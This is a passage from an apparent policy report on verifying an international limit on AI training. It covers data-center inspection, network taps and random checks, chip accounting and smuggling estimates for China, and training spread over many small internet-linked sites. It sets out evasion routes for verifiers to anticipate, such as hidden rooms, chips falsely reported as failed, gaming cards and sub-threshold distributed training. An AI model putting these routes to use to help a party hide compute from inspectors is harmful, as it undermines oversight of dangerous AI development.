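Seferis and Fist argue for this but ran no experiment. They reason that a disguise can only add activity to a job, because real training still needs its operations, speed and bandwidth. They conclude that the method would catch all three tactics, except in the case of parallel jobs that hardly need to communicate. The same problem arises when training is spread over many small sites. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight chips each.

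Seferis and Fist's argument against disguises is sound, but their scheme would flag a very large number of workloads. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days whatever they compute, so every popular AI service would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a training run. Inspectors would still have to distinguish the services from training, and Rahman and Tajdari point out that the scheme fails if cloud companies cannot classify the work on their own chips. The scheme also relies on the companies' honesty. That may be reasonable for domestic regulation, but in an agreement between rival states, a company might help its government cheat.

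### Undeclared rooms

A declared site can also contain undeclared chips, just as Iraq's main nuclear center held enrichment equipment in buildings that inspectors did not visit. The chips would not need a large room. By the chip figures given earlier, eight GB200 NVL72 racks equal about 1,300 H100s, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. They would add only 1.3 percent to the computing capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s, so a meter on the site's electricity supply might not reveal them.

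Inspectors can walk through a data center with its building plans, measure the rooms, and ask about every difference, such as a sealed space or a wall that is much too thick. AI racks need power and cooling, and a cluster of them usually needs a data connection, so inspectors can also follow cables and pipes to see whether any lead to a place where the plans show no equipment. A state could supply false plans, but visits during construction would make that harder because inspectors could photograph the building before the walls and floors are closed.

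Cameras help keep a data center from being changed after it has been inspected. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they handle inside. With cameras at the loading docks, inspectors could compare the number of racks arriving and leaving with the number in the declared halls. But cameras record only what happens after they are installed, so the first inspection would have to find any room that a state had already equipped.

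### Readiness at the end of 2026

Cankaya also describes a complete monitoring system for existing data centers. Devices called network taps copy the data that enter and leave a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only hashes, short codes that commit the operator to the data without revealing them. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into isolated on-site computers, which re-run the work and report whether the results agree.

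Random checks work well because the operator cannot predict which records will be checked. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 3,000 checks without a mismatch, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the records are false, and after 10,000, at most 0.03 percent. If every record covered an equal amount of computing, the margin at the 100,000-chip site would then shrink from 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year to less than 10^24.

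However, the formula applies only to work that left a record. Detecting unrecorded work still requires compute accounting. Cankaya has only sketched this method, and other researchers are preparing their results for publication. The paper also does not resolve how to install the taps securely or how to tell an attempt to cheat from a technical fault.

Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for taps on the links between the data center and the outside world. These would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside is more difficult.

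Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead make training physically difficult at data centers meant for inference. It would remove the high-speed network between racks, limit how fast each rack can send data, wipe the racks' memory periodically, and re-run samples of the work. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

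The 2026 debate over the plan left important questions open. Nobody knows how well training methods that communicate rarely would work at frontier scale under such limits. Re-running a program confirms that the operator ran it, but someone must still decide whether that program counts as training. The computers that re-run the work could also leak the operator's secrets if the verifier controls them.

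Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that last risk, because they let an operator prove that a computation was correct without showing the data, but they are slow. One system Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). With random checks, an operator has to prove only a tiny share of its work, and Cankaya has since written that the working paper underestimated how soon such proofs could be practical.

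The field is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But the detection experiments described here used single chips, servers with up to eight chips, or simulated data. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that will use network taps and re-run work on one rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around such technical monitoring until research made substantial progress. They considered whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready, although the success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about the secret run and how loyal those people were.

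## Where the chips for a hidden cluster could come from

A state that wants to train a secret model outside its declared data centers needs chips that inspectors have not counted. It could smuggle them, hold back some it bought before counting began, make them in an unreported factory, or report working chips as broken. It could also use gaming hardware, which an agreement might not count as AI chips.

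### The chip balance

A verifier can look for missing chips by keeping accounts:

unaccounted chips = chips made and acquired − chips declared − chips retired

If a state is honest and its records are good, the gap in its chip accounts should be close to zero after allowing for retired chips, which are those that have failed or gone out of service. When smugglers take a chip out of a third country, the gap appears in that country's accounts, not in those of the cheating state, so the accounts have to cover every country that chips pass through.

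Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small example. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, unaccounted for. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. But the missing chips could be in storage, in transit or with a legal buyer, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

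The balance also depends on knowing how many chips exist. That is more feasible for AI chips than for most electronics because production runs through very few plants. Scher and Thiergart cite a count of fewer than 20 factories that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* follows three inputs that can limit output:

- Logic wafers: silicon discs that carry the circuits that do the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.
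- Advanced packaging: the step in which TSMC joins logic and memory on a single base.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM): stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Each input provides a separate check on the number of finished chips. If memory makers shipped enough HBM for a million chips of one design but the chip company reported only 900,000, a verifier would ask where the remaining memory went. Epoch AI tests its own sales figures with this kind of comparison. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts among the sources for those figures. Converting inputs into chip counts is inexact because designs use different amounts of memory and silicon, and some chips fail on the production line.

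A treaty would need a much more precise chip count than outsiders can achieve. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. An error of 1 percent would be 220,000 H100e, enough for about 17 clusters of 13,000 H100s, each able to pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To notice that the chips for one such cluster are missing, inspectors would need to record individual chips, for example at the packaging plants.

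### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. They expect a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, and 20 such clusters would equal one large data center with 100,000 chips. If training across the 20 sites cost 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

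Inspectors searching for buildings would also end up at many of the wrong places. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some of these non-AI sites run classified government networks, and a state would resist opening them. Inspectors who got inside would still have to establish whether there were AI chips and what the chips were doing, so it may be simpler to track the chips from the start. Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching data center construction as a second source of evidence.

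The main objection to tracking chips is that it would start too late. Companies, universities and governments already own millions of AI chips, and no international body has a list of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29 percent is equivalent to more than 6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

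Growth in chip production somewhat eases the problem of chips made before tracking began. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired any chips, the untracked chips would account for 40 percent of all AI compute after one year and 16 percent after two. However, there would still be just as many of them that could go into a hidden cluster. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the decline in their share.

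Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start early by tracking resales of high-end chips, requiring large operators to report where their chips are, and paying small owners to move theirs into large data centers. A separate problem is that later records cannot fully establish how many chips a state may have set aside before a deal.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

Nobody has kept an account of chips under a treaty, but US export controls have tested how well outsiders can follow chips that somebody wants to hide. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025. Smugglers responded by sending chips through other countries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes overseas shell companies and shipments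 labeled as tea or toys.

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on chips sold in China. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations published since 2024. These cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to nearly 300,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch lowered the figure because some allegations may be wrong, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

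Epoch's central assumption was that about 25 percent of diversion becomes known, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, and a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The known cases are divided by this percentage to estimate total diversion, so the total is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent. Epoch calls the percentage the biggest source of uncertainty in the diversion estimate.

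The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. For most of the period, it assumed that a seller handled 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100e | 90 percent range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
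| Epoch AI, diversion | through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

The combined median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. But the combined range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either original estimate, because Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates and rarely drew low values from both at once. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. If both estimates share an error, such as exaggeration by the smugglers reporters interviewed, averaging will not remove it.

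CNAS modeled two smuggling routes: small orders through shell companies, and large purchases by real cloud companies that pass on some of the chips. Its median estimate for 2024 was around 140,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year was close, at 169,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

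### Customs records and the Supermicro case

Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on sellers' claims. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e.

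The gap has other possible explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporters record the next destination they know of, so a legal shipment through Hong Kong can create a mismatch. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* also notes that customs codes are too broad to separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Some of the gap may be hardware that Epoch had already counted in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, since both involve Malaysia.

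Seizures have been tiny compared with the trade gap. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Malaysia announced another seizure, worth 12.2 million US dollars, in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together they come to roughly 25 million US dollars, less than 1 percent of the trade gap for the preceding two years. C4ADS searched trade records for explicit mentions of restricted chips and found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It considers this count almost certainly too low.

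The Supermicro case is the largest chip-smuggling case so far. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that on March 19, 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the American server maker and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, forged documents and set up dummy equipment to pass audits. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, a front company received servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment specifically states that $510 million worth reached China, but it also alleges that most of the front company's servers ended up there. These remain allegations. Dummy equipment could also fool treaty inspectors who only count boxes, so they would have to read the chips' serial numbers or make the chips compute something.

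Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes Nvidia's claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Nvidia said this in 2025, before the Supermicro arrests, and there is now evidence against it. In one case that Epoch AI counted, a defendant accepted in a plea agreement that chips reached China. Nvidia knows its direct customers but cannot see every resale, and it loses sales when export rules tighten. Its checks may also miss diversion. A broker's $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site Nvidia inspection, yet Epoch AI lists those chips among the smuggling cases.

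A finished model can carry a trace of the hardware it was trained on. Training starts from random-looking numbers that a chip generates, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) recovered remnants of this pattern from published model weights. Six recent models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, Nvidia's newer, export-restricted generation of chips. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

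Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The estimate strengthens the case that Chinese developers can use restricted chips at scale, but it does not show that anyone smuggled them, because the companies could have rented chips abroad. The method requires the model's weights, which a state with a secret model would not publish.

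### What the hidden share implies for a treaty

Epoch AI's median estimate exceeds the documented cases by more than 360,000 H100e, enough for 27 clusters that could each pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict clusters hundreds of times smaller than these. A verifier can take estimates this uncertain as a warning that smuggling is common, but cannot use them to conclude that a state has no hidden cluster.

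Smugglers may also be caught too late to prevent a training run. The $510 million of servers specified in the Supermicro indictment reached China in April and May 2025. At the case's average price, they amount to about 29,000 H100e, which could exceed 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. The arrests came about ten months later. US officials had suspicions earlier, since they put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment became public, but a training run could still have ended before anyone acted. Discovering a smuggler does reveal earlier deliveries, which may help inspectors find the chips.

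Chips could be easier to track under a treaty than they have been under export controls. When CNAS wrote in 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces those controls, had a total budget of $191 million and no general system for tracking chips after export. China had no duty to report anything. Under a treaty, both governments would have to account for their chips.

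However, some of the evidence behind today's estimates would disappear if a government were buying chips for a secret program. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters, and importers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs. A government hiding a program would buy quietly and could falsify its own trade figures.

The evidence on smuggling into China also covers only one side of a US–China agreement. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. The United States could build a hidden cluster without smuggling, by leaving some of its chips out of its declaration. China would then have to check that declaration against the records of American chip designers and their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea.

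### Gaming cards and older chips

A cheater might evade the chip balance by using hardware it doesn't count. US export rules define controlled chips by their total performance, their performance relative to size, and whether the maker markets them for data centers. Scher and Thiergart adopt this definition but warn that it may become inadequate, noting that US officials have already had to revise it.

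The table compares an H100 with the older A100 and the RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025. The specifications are Nvidia's, and speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic in the mode normally used for training.

| | H100 | A100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 989 trillion | 312 trillion | 210 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
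| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 400 W | 575 W |
| Number with the speed of 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 32,000 | 47,000 |
| Power for that number of chips | 7 MW | 13 MW | 27 MW |

At their original list price of $2,000 each, the 47,000 gaming cards would cost $94 million, compared with roughly $310 million for 10,000 H100s at the 2025 price. The gaming cards would also have enough memory in total, although each could hold only a small part of a large model.

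The main weakness of the RTX 5090 is that it lacks the fast direct connection that data center chips use, so the cards would sit idle longer while data moves between them. If they achieved half the utilization of H100s, the state would need 94,000 cards, which would draw 54 MW, not counting cooling and the rest of each computer. Electricity and maintenance costs would reduce the price advantage, and a larger site would be easier to find.

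A100s are a more practical substitute because they have fast links and as much memory as an H100. However, they lack the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that H100s can use to speed up training. Matching H100s that use this format doubles the number of A100s needed, to about 63,000.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer cards. That seems reasonable for 47,000 cards, but less so for small clusters. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e is equivalent in raw speed to about 50 A100s or 75 gaming cards, which a university laboratory could own for ordinary reasons. If the treaty covered gaming cards, inspectors might have to monitor private hardware, but excluding those cards would let a state use them to build a cluster without breaking the registration rule.

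### Failed chips

Chip failures would only modestly increase the number of chips a hidden cluster needs. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year, or somewhat fewer if some worked again after a restart or repair. A secret 90-day run on 13,000 H100s would have around 290 such failures, which the operator could cover with a few hundred spares.

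A cluster that runs for years would regularly need replacement chips. An operator would normally return a faulty chip to the manufacturer, but the serial number could reveal that the chip was missing from the state's declaration. The operator of a hidden cluster would therefore have to repair faulty chips, go without them or find more.

The more serious risk is that a state could report working chips in its declared data centers as failed and move them to a hidden one. At the same rate, a state with a million declared H100s could plausibly report 90,000 failures a year. If one in seven of those chips still worked, the state would have almost enough for a 13,000-chip cluster, and all its chips would still appear to be accounted for. Inspectors would have to test the chips reported as failed, or watch the operator destroy them, before subtracting them from the state's total.

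### Undeclared production

A state that can make its own chips does not need to smuggle them in. Under a US–China agreement, this applies most clearly to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has passed Nvidia as China's main supplier of AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. Huawei's production is still small globally. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

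Even that output matters for a secret training run. About 22,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips match the computing power of 13,000 H100s. Making them in a completely secret factory would be difficult, because a state would have to obtain the specialized machines, materials and engineers that advanced chipmaking needs without anyone noticing.

Hiding part of the output of a known factory is easier. Some chips on every wafer do not work, and outsiders do not know exactly how many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory produces 400,000 chips a year and 60 percent of them work, but it reports that only 50 percent do. It would have 40,000 working chips that appear in no record. If they were 910Cs, they would equal 24,000 H100e.

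Hidden chips need HBM too, so memory supplies provide a check on this. Huawei still depends partly on foreign memory, and Epoch AI projects that without it, the company's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. While this dependence lasts, verifiers can compare foreign suppliers' deliveries with the number of chips that China reports. The check would be much weaker if Chinese companies made enough HBM themselves, because China would then control the records for both memory and chips.

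Chips can also come from a factory whose owner does not know the real customer. CNAS counts TSMC-made Ascend chips among China's sources of AI compute, and in 2025 US authorities were investigating TSMC's role in supplying Huawei. An accurate count of TSMC's wafers would have included these chips, but they would have been listed under the wrong buyer. The verifier therefore has to check who receives the chips as well as how many leave the factory.

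### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, move and retirement. It would make the chip balance far more precise, because inspectors could ask for a particular missing chip. In 2025, CNAS proposed that, as a first step, BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled AI chip or transfers it to a new owner.

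The registry still needs a way to confirm that chips are where their owners claim. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could begin this immediately if they agreed to allow access. The alternative is a remote check. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay:

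maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds is no more than 300 km from it. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The check therefore works well for confirming that a chip is near the server, and it can reveal the chip's general area without exposing what the chip is doing.

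Location verification depends on keeping the chip's key secret. Someone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect that reliable checks would need better protection against tampering, either in new chips or in a security processor added to old ones. CNAS favors starting with software, which would help sooner against ordinary smugglers. A rival government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chips would be much harder to stop.

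A chip that stops replying to remote checks may have failed, lost its connection or been moved to a hidden site. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, about 250 chips a day would stop replying in a registry of a million. Inspectors would have to find and examine them, or at least a random sample. Remote checks also cannot find a chip that was never registered, whether it came from an old stockpile or a secret production line.

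As of late 2026, the rules in force mostly cover shipments. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping AI chips of US origin in 2025, according to Fortune. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that on November 16, 2026, BIS issued rules requiring licenses for advanced chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The investigation also found Chinese companies offering to send restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. A license records the intended recipient when the chips leave, but a registry would also have to track later sales.

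Location checks for chips exist in an early form. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that customers could use to check where their chips were. This can help honest owners find stolen hardware, but a treaty would need checks that owners cannot switch off unnoticed, servers that both governments trust, and inspectors with the right to look for chips that do not respond.

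## Training spread over many small sites

A state with uncounted chips could install a few in each of many offices, warehouses or laboratories and use them all to train a single model over the internet. Each site would be too small to require registration, and none would look like a data center. Slow connections used to rule this out, but since 2023 researchers have made it work for medium-sized models. A verifier needs to know how much larger a model could be trained this way.

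### Why training normally needs one cluster

A large model, together with the extra data that training produces, does not fit in one chip's memory. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that developers therefore divide the work among many chips that advance in lockstep. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their corrections so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one failed chip can halt the whole run.

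The averaging also needs very fast links. The corrections for a model with 72 billion weights take 144 GB at 16-bit precision. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, standard in modern data centers, can carry them in about three seconds. An internet connection of 100 megabits per second would need more than three hours, although the computing for each step may take less than a minute.

### Fewer and smaller updates

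Researchers have shortened the time sites spend waiting for updates by having them exchange updates less often and by making each update smaller. In local SGD, which Stich introduced in 2019, each copy of the model trains alone for a number of steps, H, before the sites average their copies. With H = 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they averaged after every step. The copies diverge between averages because each learns from different data, so a larger H reduces the model's quality somewhat.

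DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, adapted this idea to language models. Each site starts from the shared model θ, trains for H steps and ends up with its own version. The sites then exchange the differences and use the average to update the shared model:

difference = θ − site's version

new θ = θ − α × (average difference)

The factor α sets how far the shared model moves. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in parts while the chips keep working. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which merges updates as soon as enough sites have sent them, so a run can continue after losing some sites and can mix different kinds of chip.

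Compression reduces the traffic further. In a method called SparseLoCo, a site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounds each to 2 bits. It keeps the remainder and adds it to its next update, so little is lost for good. The chosen values and their positions take 896 bits, instead of 131,072 for all 4,096 changes, a 146-fold reduction. With H = 30 as well, total traffic falls more than 4,000-fold.

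### Rahman's simulation

Rahman asked whether a well-funded developer could exceed the main training limits using only sites too small to require registration. The scenario assumes that each site has an internet connection of 100 megabits per second and at most 16 H100e, which is the registration limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It also assumes that an authority is actively searching for such a network.

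The developer has 740 days to complete the training run. Rahman bases this limit on how long a run can last before a competitor who starts later, with better chips, algorithms and funding, would overtake it. At current rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow progress enough to extend it to two years.

The simulation starts from the raw compute, meaning all the operations that the chips perform for the run, and applies a series of discounts:

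effective compute = raw compute × loss factors

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × size penalty

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and Rahman estimated the loss factors from published experiments.

- Infrequent updates cost 2 to 10 percent of the compute.
- Compression costs about 1 percent, even at 150-fold.
- Averaging many copies usually costs the most, and leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute. Two copies can each find a good solution whose average is worse than either.
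- Splitting one copy across several sites adds a further loss, because the sites must compress the intermediate results they pass to each other. This applies only in some of the largest runs.
- The size penalty reflects the limited memory at each site. A developer who cannot fit a larger model has to train a small one on far more data than is efficient.

The table gives the cheapest arrangement that the simulation found for each level of effective compute.

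| Effective compute, FLOP | Comparable limit or model | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
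| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

If a law counts the operations that chips actually perform, a developer would cross its limit with less hardware than this. In the 10^25 case, the loss factors multiply to 0.37, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The cheapest result depends more on a long training time than on new algorithms. As calculated earlier, 16 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about two years, and Rahman's simulation needs a second site mainly because it assumes less efficient chips. The draft treaty would have this gap even without DiLoCo.

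At 10^26 FLOP, spreading training over many small sites becomes very wasteful. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s and run for two years. In one well-connected cluster, the same chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days. A state would accept this inefficiency only if it were confident of hiding thousands of small sites but not of hiding one large one.

Hardware cost also depends on connection speed. For 10^25 FLOP, it falls to $13 million at one gigabit per second and rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. Latency makes almost no difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

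### The largest real run

The best practical test so far is a model with 72 billion weights that more than 70 participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Up to 20 sites contributed to each update, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the draft treaty's ban threshold and less than 0.5% of 10^26.

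Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 percent against 84.3). The two models had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spreading out the chips. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

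The sites computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this figure for connections of up to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. However, their compression settings imply updates of about 2 GB each, and every site downloaded all the others' updates. With 20 sites, that would take around ten minutes at the stated speed, much longer than the reported 70 seconds. The speed limit may have applied to each chip instead of each site. If so, the run is weaker evidence for training over connections as slow as those in Rahman's scenario.

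Even the smallest Covenant site would have had to register under the draft treaty, because its eight B200s equal about 18 H100e by the chip figures given earlier.

In other respects a state would have an easier task than Covenant did, because it would control all its sites and could trust their work. Covenant had to screen contributions from strangers, and on average it used only 16.9 of the 24.4 updates it received each round.

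Projects since then have announced larger models, but as far as public reports show, none has completed a larger run. Covenant ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. After the Covenant team left, its successor on the network planned a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The successor's first pretrained model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion weights. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned model with 110 billion weights, which were still random at the time.

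Two other Bittensor projects reported progress in mid-2026. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, covered a demonstration in which four sites connected over the internet trained a 176-billion-weight model, though this was not a full training run. Victor later reported an early run of a 100-billion-weight model, Orion, at more than 65 percent of data center efficiency. Neither report shows that the method works with hundreds of sites.

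### Passing a limit without reaching the frontier

The simulation's loss factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion weights. Rahman extrapolates up to 250-fold in the number of copies. The results for the lower limits depend much less on this extrapolation, because two sites are well within the tested range and 34 are not far beyond the 20 in Covenant. The 10^26 result requires more than 2,000 copies, far more than anyone has tried.

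Rahman acknowledges this uncertainty. With more cautious assumptions about splitting a model across sites, quality-adjusted compute in a 2,000-site network would fall by 49 percent. But the simulation assumes that performance worsens beyond the tested range, and some of its assumptions have already proved too pessimistic. Before Covenant, its default was 16-fold compression instead of 150-fold.

The last column of the table shows a larger problem for the claim of frontier capability. Moving from GPT-5's level to 10^26 FLOP adds about $1.5 billion to the cost but raises quality-adjusted compute only from 1.9 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher figure is roughly the training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and less than a third of GPT-5's. Extra chips help little at this point because each site's memory still limits the model's size.

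The developer might also run out of data. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and estimates that training needs tens of trillions of tokens. But the 10^26 case involves about 2.5 × 10^26 raw FLOP and a model with 180 billion weights. At the standard six operations per weight per token, that is more than 200 trillion tokens, compared with about 16 trillion for Llama 3.1-405B. The developer could repeat data to fill the gap, but each repetition would help less.

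Rahman nevertheless concludes that spread-out training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The simulation supports only the narrower claim that a developer could exceed the legal limits and train a model as capable as one produced by about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient, centralized training. With 2026 algorithms, such a model should be considerably better than GPT-4. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread out than the initial training, could improve it further, but a competitor with a large cluster could use the same techniques with more compute.

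How reassuring the plateau is depends on the agreement. It helps if the purpose is to stop a rival from secretly matching the best models. But under the draft treaty, a model worth 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be at 20 times the ban's threshold, and it could give the cheating state a lead if everyone else complied.

### One coordinator or many contributors

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites. Companies already do this openly with large data centers, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the chips and no central body controls the run.

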